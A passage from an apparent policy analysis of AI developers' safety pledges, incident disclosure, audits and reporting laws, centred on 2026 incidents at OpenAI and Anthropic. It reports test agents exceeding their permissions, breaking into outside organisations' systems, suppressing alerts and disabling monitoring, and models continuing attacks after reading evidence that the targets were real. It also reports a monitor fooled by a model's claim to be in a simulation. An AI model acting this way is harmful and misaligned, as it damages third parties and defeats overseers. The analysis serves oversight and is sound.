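A developer may also revise a promise because it has learned that the promise was a mistake. Several facts favour this view of Anthropic. The company had said early on that it would update its policy, and it had warned in the footnote in version 2.2 that it might lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. It announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions available. It also made the change before it had to keep its promise to pause in the situation it was worried about.

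On the other hand, it is not obvious what Anthropic had learned, since careless rivals were a foreseeable problem in 2023. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Because critics had predicted the revision from commercial motives alone, it is weak evidence that Anthropic had better motives.

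Openly withdrawing a promise should lower a developer's reputation less than being caught evading it. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are committed, meaning that they would keep any promise still in force, but that 15 of them come to think a promise is misguided and openly withdraw it before it comes due. Of the 50 opportunistic developers, 20 also withdraw it openly, 20 leave it in place and quietly evade it, and 10 keep it. Of the 35 that withdraw openly, 15 are committed, so an open withdrawal lowers a developer's reputation, measured as the chance that it is committed, only from 50% to 43%. Being caught evading the promise would lower it to zero, because only opportunistic developers evade.

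If audiences treated openly revising a promise the same as quietly evading it, developers would have a reason to evade quietly. But if revision had no consequences, promises would not bind developers, who could withdraw them the day before they mattered. How much notice a company gives therefore matters. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them the same day. If a developer had to wait a year before a weaker promise applied, it could not use the revision to release a model that was already finished, so outsiders would have more reason to believe its explanation for the change.

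### Does scrutiny lead developers to promise less?

The third explanation is that developers weakened their pledges because outsiders had become better at detecting breaches. Suppose a developer gains 3 units of trust by making a strict promise, or 1 unit by making a vague promise that nobody can show to be broken. There is a 30% chance that the developer will have to act on the strict promise. If outsiders catch half of all breaches and the developer loses 5 units when they do, a developer that plans to break the strict promise expects to lose 0.75 units (0.3 × 0.5 × 5). That leaves it with 2.25 units, so it still does better with the strict promise than with the vague one.

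Now suppose outsiders catch every breach and the loss is 10. The expected loss is 3, so a strict promise that the developer plans to break is worth nothing to it. The developer can switch to the vague promise, or make the strict one and keep it. If keeping it when it comes due would impose a burden of c, the strict promise is worth 3 − 0.3c, which is more than 1 only if c is below about 6.7. In this example, closer scrutiny makes developers keep their less burdensome promises and withdraw the most burdensome ones.

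Karnofsky's account partly supports this explanation, because the pressure he describes came from a public promise with thresholds that outsiders could read. Anthropic's response to California's Senate Bill 53, which makes a large developer's published framework binding, supports it more strongly. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher reports that this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carried no legal penalty.

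Anthropic says it wanted the voluntary policy to focus on its most important measures and other documents to cover legal requirements, which is reasonable for a company that operates under several different laws. But a company that expected to keep its detailed promises anyway would have had little to fear from including them in the binding document, apart from disputes over their wording. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, so embarrassment or lawsuits may have worried Anthropic more than the fine.

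The indexes probably did little to cause the retreat. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge how demanding a company's promises are as well as whether it keeps them, so making fewer promises would not necessarily improve its grade. They criticised Anthropic for weakening its own promises, and companies that cared mainly about this grade would have had a reason to keep the pledge.

A weaker promise may also make Anthropic's risk reports more candid than its old test results. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic now has less reason to play down what its models can do, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold no longer automatically triggers a pause. To test this, researchers could compare how Anthropic handled uncertain results before and after February 2026, ideally by giving the same evidence to reviewers who do not know which policy applied.

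### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The three explanations overlap, and all predict that developers would drop promises that are hard to keep before easier ones. They differ more in what they predict would happen next.

If competition weakened developers' pledges, the pledges should become stronger when a developer gains a clear lead or when rivals accept the same limits. Pledges that do not slow a developer down should survive no matter who is ahead. Another test, based on Anthropic's own text, is whether the company goes ahead with a highly capable model without a strong argument that the risk is contained, despite clear evidence that no one else is close. If it does, competition does not explain its decision.

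Developers who revise their commitments honestly should do so in response to new evidence about risks or safeguards, and should sometimes make a promise stricter even when that hurts their business. There are some signs of tightening. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But a framework can cover more risks and still require less when a model turns out to be dangerous, so the test should be whether a developer ever tightens a promise that would delay a release.

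If scrutiny caused the four companies to weaken their promises, developers would be expected to do so soon after new laws or audits make breaches easier to prove, and to cut precise promises more than vague ones. Companies that attract little scrutiny would be expected to keep theirs. This last prediction cannot be tested with the present data, because Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks to weaken. The four companies that retreated are also among those under the most competitive pressure, so the effects of competition and scrutiny are hard to separate.

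None of the scores can show whether publication kept developers to their commitments. Each records what companies had published by a certain date, after commitments, competition, new laws and criticism had all had time to influence them. A better study would date every change to every framework and compare those dates with the dates of rivals' releases, new laws and the developer's own test results. Even then, with only four companies and a handful of major revisions, any pattern could easily be coincidence. Internal records would help more, because they would show when a company first considered dropping a pledge and whether it was then worried about a rival, a regulator or a flaw in the pledge itself.

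## What did developers change after the AI incidents disclosed in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies later published timelines of the incidents, and in November an Australian minister released the government's emails about another OpenAI incident. These records show some of what the companies did before outsiders knew there was a problem, which scores based on published policies cannot show.

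### Who disclosed first, and how quickly?

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer realised | When it told those affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | From Anthropic on 30 July |
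| An earlier Anthropic model breaks into outside systems | January | August or early September | By early September | From Anthropic in early September |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September | From the prime minister on 23 September |

OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent about the security incident that Hugging Face announced on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found signs that its own agents were involved. When it contacted Hugging Face again, it learned that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) told the public a day later, under a headline about the two companies partnering to address the incident.

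Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of its search to 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Keeping the incidents secret would also have required the silence of Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, but a developer that cared only about exposure might well have taken that risk. However, being the second developer to admit such an incident probably hurts less than being the first, and Anthropic used the announcement to list ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

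The Medicare case went much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from the documents the minister released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It used an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

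OpenAI might have avoided detection if it had said nothing. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face by August, and a cover-up that later came out would have hurt it far more than it would have a year earlier.

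### What OpenAI did before outsiders knew

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

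OpenAI responded much more strongly after 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It also locked away the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) noted that OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August.

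Publicity may not explain the difference, even though the company, the group of agents and the month were the same. By 20 July OpenAI had also learned that its agents had harmed somebody else, and it might have reacted just as strongly if it had found this out in private. The evidence does show that private warnings were not enough to make OpenAI stop its evaluations for more than about two days.

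One reason was that the warnings did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that in early July these leaders did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. The reputation models treat a developer as a single decision-maker that knows what it has done. But a company whose staff do not pass on bad news may break its commitments even if its leaders have every incentive to keep them. A larger penalty would help only if it made the leaders improve the flow of information.

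Several of OpenAI's changes address this problem. It expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, the evaluation had continued after staff looked into the alert. OpenAI also said it would specify who has authority to pause or end an activity.

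OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after studying the attack in detail, so the monitoring may do less well against a new kind of attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings, which were public because OpenAI had included them in its own report.

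### What Anthropic changed, and what it had already begun

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, a week before the public learned of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what followed. The company paused outside evaluations of unreleased models for longer than its own. It also paused, for several weeks, the higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Some of the riskiest training tasks were still on hold at the end of August.

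When evaluations resumed, Anthropic had a new system that could block a model's attempt to escape from a test and alert a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate the tests from the internet by default, check the isolation beforehand and monitor the models throughout.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to run the search that led to these changes, before outsiders had any new reason to distrust Anthropic. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI that such break-ins were possible, or it may have expected somebody to ask whether its own models had done the same. Similarly, in Johnson's study of safety violations, one factory's bad publicity affected neighbouring factories.

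Some of the changes that Anthropic described in August were unrelated to the incidents. About 150 product engineers had moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in early April. The company had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring, after flawed tasks began to appear faster than staff could fix them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless reported the transfer of engineers as one of the new measures. Judging the effect of disclosure from Anthropic's August announcements would likewise mistake earlier changes for responses to the incidents.

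The spring effort shows that a developer can accept disruption without a public incident prompting it. Anthropic says it acted because its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. These reasons are also commercial, since theft of its models would hurt the company. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments, where the incidents happened.

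### When a quick disclosure is wrong

In its July announcement, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests rather than in the models' behaviour. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their written reasoning suggested they thought the real systems were part of a simulation.

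Anthropic withdrew this explanation in an alignment assessment published in early September. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a task. One model kept attacking after researchers edited its records to show more clearly that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs, and that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

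A quick first report can therefore be too favourable to the company that writes it. It would still be better for developers to report the facts at once and explain the causes later. The affected organisations needed to know about the break-ins whatever had caused them. Anthropic's correction is also some evidence of candour, though METR was about to examine the same incidents and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

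Preparing for the outside assessment also led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident, before METR had published anything about the case. While gathering material for METR, the company found a set of records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and reported finding no other incidents as serious.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

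The bigger restriction was on dates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. All three warnings described above came earlier. OpenAI reported those warnings itself, but the investigators had no mandate to check why staff had not acted on them or whether there were others.

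A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the company's response to the warnings, but less convincing about the agents' behaviour, on which the investigators produced a 91-page report, more than twice as long as OpenAI's own.

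METR wants much more access for investigations into root causes. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, lists what this would include: running the models, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Anthropic's later agreement with METR partly meets these requests. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic may have offered better terms than OpenAI because critics had attacked OpenAI's, or because it wanted a more thorough answer.

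### From a month's delay to 48 hours

The best evidence that publicity changed a developer's conduct comes from how quickly OpenAI notified the organisations its agents had affected. It waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that, in the week before the October hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a different breach within 48 hours.

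Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. Monitoring can explain why OpenAI discovered the second breach sooner, but not the month that passed after the company had recorded the first one. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He said OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately, even with only partial information.

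OpenAI is not known to have learned anything about its models between August and October that required this change, but Prime Minister Albanese did publicly criticise the delay in that time. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's apology of 28 September, includes a section on rebuilding trust with Australians. This fits the reputation models well, though it is only one case, and OpenAI knew it would soon face questions in parliament. A better test would be whether OpenAI acts as quickly when the affected organisation is obscure and no hearing is coming up.

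Caution may not fully explain the delay. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which appears to repost another outlet's article, reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's Sam Altman in September, about a week before the government was formally told of the breach. If that is right, OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach when the two met, but it is unclear whether Altman did.

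### What the changes cost

OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on searching its records for other incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. That works out at roughly $3 per chip per hour, so most of the figure may be the value of computing time that OpenAI could have used for something else. Kwon said that the share of computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". Information Age reported no earlier figure, so the size of the increase is unclear.

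OpenAI probably sacrificed less than it might seem by stopping work on the research model. The model was a prototype that the company did not intend to release, so OpenAI lost research time and computing power but no expected sales. Anthropic's pauses likewise slowed testing and training without taking a product off the market. These were real sacrifices, but they are weak evidence of whether either company would give up a finished model that customers were waiting for.

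The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test because OpenAI had planned to release it. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI put off a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian breaches became public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) gives a reason from inside the company: the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

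That reason might have been enough by itself, but Australians were also angry that week about agents exceeding their authority. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how OpenAI handled similar test results before July.

The developers chose to take on all of these burdens. The burdens do not measure any loss of customers or staff, so they are not evidence that the audience penalized the developers.

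### What did official inquiries add?

In the United States, Greg Casar questioned Anthropic on 10 August and received an answer two weeks later. On 2 September he wrote that the answer was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the records he wanted or said how often its models had gone beyond their authorised environments inside the company. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three known incidents were the only ones, and within days the company disclosed a fourth.

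Casar used OpenAI's technical report as a standard, asking Anthropic to commit to one "of comparable depth". The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts this pressure, since a detailed report from one developer makes a rival's omissions easier to notice. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure also brought it more demands, whereas a developer that had never searched its records would not have received this letter.

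Australia held a parliamentary inquiry and a rapid review by government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and another was to draw up options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although its own handling of OpenAI's email was part of the incident. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell how critically the review examined the agency.

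Existing law seems to have played little part in OpenAI's response to Australia. According to HeadTopics, the breach did not violate any current law, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the hack minor, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay in reporting it. He criticised the delay more than the breach, which is roughly the right response from anyone who wants developers to report their incidents.

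Fear of future legal trouble may have mattered more. OpenAI hired outside lawyers after the Hugging Face break-in, and the lawyers brought in technical experts. Companies often do this after a breach, partly because it can help keep the experts' findings out of court, so it is only weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. California sued OpenAI in November, after the company had made most of the changes described here. At the October hearing, Kwon supported mandatory reporting because it would set "clear expectations". An established company might also want its rivals to face the same rule.

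### The incidents that nobody disclosed

By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It had published six new cases in September. One incident can affect many organisations, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the well-known cases are a small and unusual selection. OpenAI's search of its records also goes back only to November 2025.

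Victims are unlikely to reveal the incidents that developers don't disclose. Of the organisations discussed here, only Hugging Face is known to have detected a break-in by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but this happened during a test the institute was running. For most other incidents, the public depends on developers to search their own records and publish what they find.

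Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The company's wider scan did find all four again, which is reassuring, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that there was nothing else as serious.

Without knowing about the incidents that stay secret, outsiders also can't measure how much publicity achieves. Suppose developers make serious changes after 90 of every 100 public incidents. Publicity makes no difference if they also do so after 90 of every 100 secret ones, but a large difference if they do so after only 30. Outsiders couldn't tell which was the case, because they would see only the public incidents. They know how OpenAI reacted to its private warnings in May, June and early July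 only because a worse incident followed.

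## Which rules for audits and incident reports would reward kept promises?

A developer that hides an incident loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Lawmakers have begun to change this by requiring reports, protecting whistleblowers and setting standards for auditors. Whether these rules give developers more reason to keep their commitments depends on who reads the reports, who picks the auditor and how the law treats a company that admits a fault.

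### Which rules carry penalties?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, comply with it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. An earlier draft set the limit at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

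The EU's AI Act allows much harsher penalties. A company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

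| Rule or pledge | Main requirement | Risk for a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow a published framework and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
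| White House accord | Bring in an outside auditor or evaluator | Loss of trust |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's | Loss of trust |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, and alleged that the company's safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could be worth far more.

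### Which incidents should developers report?

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and divide the design of a system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident it covers, how close to real harm an incident must come to be reported, how the authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

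California's SB 53 sets a very high bar for harm. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

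A system that covers only disasters can do little for everyday incentives, because outsiders may wait years for a report. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to widen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring, so the change might have burdened its rivals more. The proposal could still be a good one, because a developer can more easily afford a safeguard that its competitors must also pay for.

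SB 53 also makes hidden incidents more likely to come out, by forbidding developers to punish certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. In the earlier example, ten employees each had a 5% chance of revealing an incident, which made exposure about 40% likely. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 10%, exposure would be 65% likely. But these protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. If four of the ten qualified, the chance would rise only to 52%. (The others still have California's general whistleblower protections.)

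### Public or confidential?

Under SB 53, the public sees a developer's framework and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. Incident reports and assessments of models used inside the company go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to request them. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report that combines the incident data and leaves out names.

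Leaving out developers' names removes most of the effect on reputation. Suppose five developers are covered and a named developer loses 10 units of trust after an incident. If the public knows only that one of the five had an incident, and suspects them all equally, each loses 2. A developer that prevents an incident then avoids losing 2 units instead of 10, and its rivals get the rest of the benefit. The office could still form an opinion of each developer, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release.

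In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a developer that must publish whatever it finds may avoid examining its own practices too closely. Rivals could also speed up if they learn that a company has moved computing power to internal research.

Their answer is tiered disclosure for the models that companies use in their own research and operations. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues give priority to four items:

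- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last item would strengthen incentives the most, because a named company would publish a figure about its own conduct that an auditor could check. The first and third could easily turn into general descriptions. Charnock and colleagues let developers decide what goes in the public tier until the risks of disclosure are clearer, so a company could move an embarrassing figure into the confidential tier. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the list of public items and allowing developers to withhold only details that would help attackers or competitors.

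Outsiders also need a way to check the confidential tier. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has only weak incentives to do so because its reports leave a written record. That record deters lying only if somebody can later discover the truth. Charnock and colleagues cite a recent assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such access makes a false report riskier, but the four companies granted it voluntarily.

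SB 53 handles redactions well. A developer that removes something from a public document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Readers then know that something is missing and can ask why one company redacts much more than another.

### Fixed deadlines or the developer's choice?

A fixed deadline prevents a developer from withholding bad news until after a product launch or funding round. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

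If the 15-day rule had covered the intrusion by OpenAI's model into Australia's Medicare portal, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to California. SB 53 does not generally require a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into, which usually most needs to know.

The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. Regulators could address this by requiring a statement every quarter, even when there is nothing to report. A developer that hid an incident would then have to lie instead of staying silent, and SB 53 already penalises materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The statement should also describe how the developer looked for incidents, because otherwise a company that never looked could say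 in good faith that it had found none.

Charnock and colleagues compare fixed schedules for reports on internal models with reports after each significant change. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. Reports after each change give readers more information, but rely on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. SB 53 sets a similar three-month schedule for its confidential summaries, but lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" instead.

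Reporting quickly can make a first report less accurate. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a short, plain description of the incident and allowing the developer to amend it later. A company can then report the facts before it understands the causes. Anthropic, for example, got the causes wrong in its first account of its own break-ins.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved with each new model, but it does not require an audit. In September 2026 California added two laws about assessors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

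A register can help even if developers still choose their own auditors. Suppose five auditors all give false alarms 5% of the time, but catch 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of breaches. In the trust game with this false alarm rate and a discount factor of 0.9, an opportunistic developer keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is at least 37%.

| How the developer gets its auditor | Chance of catching a breach | Does an opportunistic developer keep its promise? |
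|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely | 30% | No |
| Chooses from a register that excludes the weakest auditor | 40% | Yes |
| Gets one at random, after the work is done | 50% on average | Yes |

The register works here because it excludes the auditor who misses the most breaches. Standards for credentials or financial independence might not exclude that auditor. A regulator would have to repeat some of the auditors' work to find out which ones are lenient, as researchers did in the Gujarat trial. Publishing the results would also help, since customers could then trust a developer less for choosing a lenient auditor.

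*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts warned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper lists random assignment as one way to limit such conflicts of interest. But few organisations can test the most capable models, and many of them also need access to those models for their research. An evaluator could be lenient for fear of losing access even if a central fund paid its fees, so the law would need to protect access as well as payment.

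The pledges on outside evaluators leave the choice with the developer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several proposals that might remove that choice. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to have outside evaluators embedded in the company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US brokers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed creating a body that would test models before release.

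A standards body could collect fees from every developer and assign the testers, so that no auditor would need to please a particular client. But the developers would still fund the body as a group, and might agree to keep the tests easy. Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models instead. Rivals have the skill to find faults and little reason to overlook them, but they have a reason to exaggerate them.

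Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Even a good audit gives an opportunistic company no reason to change if the findings reach nobody with power over it.

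### How long should the record stay visible?

A public record of a breach deters less if it is soon deleted, but a permanent one may leave a developer no way to recover. Suppose a breach reduces a developer's payoff by 1 in each later period that the record is public, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted loss is 3.7 if the record lasts five periods, 7.9 if it lasts twenty, and 9 if it is permanent. Deleting the record after twenty periods would keep 88% of the deterrent effect of a permanent one.

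How the register treats repeated breaches may matter more. If it shows only whether a developer has had any breach in the last ten periods, the developer loses 5.9 from the first breach. A second breach one period later extends the bad record by only one period, so the developer loses only about 0.35 more. A developer with a bad record would have almost nothing to lose from another breach. A register that lists each breach separately, along with what the developer did about it, gives that developer a reason to avoid another.

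SB 53 does little to create a lasting public record. The yearly incident report will cover only the period since the previous one. Developers must keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, but they don't have to keep old versions of their frameworks online. A public archive of frameworks would be cheap, and readers would not have to rely on companies or volunteers to preserve abandoned promises.

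### Should an honest report lower the penalty?

California's attorney general used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in a lawsuit, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He cited OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

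Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. However, the attorney general's office also complains that OpenAI has left detailed questions about the incidents unanswered, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case could encourage disclosure if the court counted the published reports in OpenAI's favor and the unanswered questions against it.

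A safe harbour would guarantee in advance that a company is protected from some of the consequences of an honest report. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe supported the idea because a developer or evaluator that reveals a danger before there is a remedy could face lawsuits and bad publicity. They also wanted a trusted third party outside government and industry to receive reports, and cited NASA's aviation reporting system.

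The objection is that a safe harbour can shield negligence. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against certain civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. A developer with that defence might have less reason to fix a danger the certifier missed.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the safe harbour covers. Suppose an incident would make a developer liable for 40 in compensation to victims and a fine of 20. If the developer hides the incident, it has a 70% chance of being exposed and paying both, so it expects to lose 42. A precaution that costs 1.5 would lower the chance of an incident from 10% to 5%.

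| Rule for a developer that reports | Loss if it reports | Does it report? | What the precaution saves on average | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 60 | No | 2.1 | Yes |
| The state waives the fine | 40 | Yes | 2.0 | Yes |
| The state waives the fine and victims cannot sue | 0 | Yes | 0 | No |

With these numbers, waiving the fine gets the developer to report and barely changes its incentive to be careful. Also ending its liability to victims removes that incentive. A sensible safe harbour would therefore keep developers liable to victims and exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, much as the aviation waiver excludes accidents and crimes. It should also expire quickly, so that a developer can't delay reporting until a journalist calls.

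SB 53 has only a narrow protection of this kind. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The law does not guarantee a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own failure to follow its framework, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### What happens when the law makes a framework binding?

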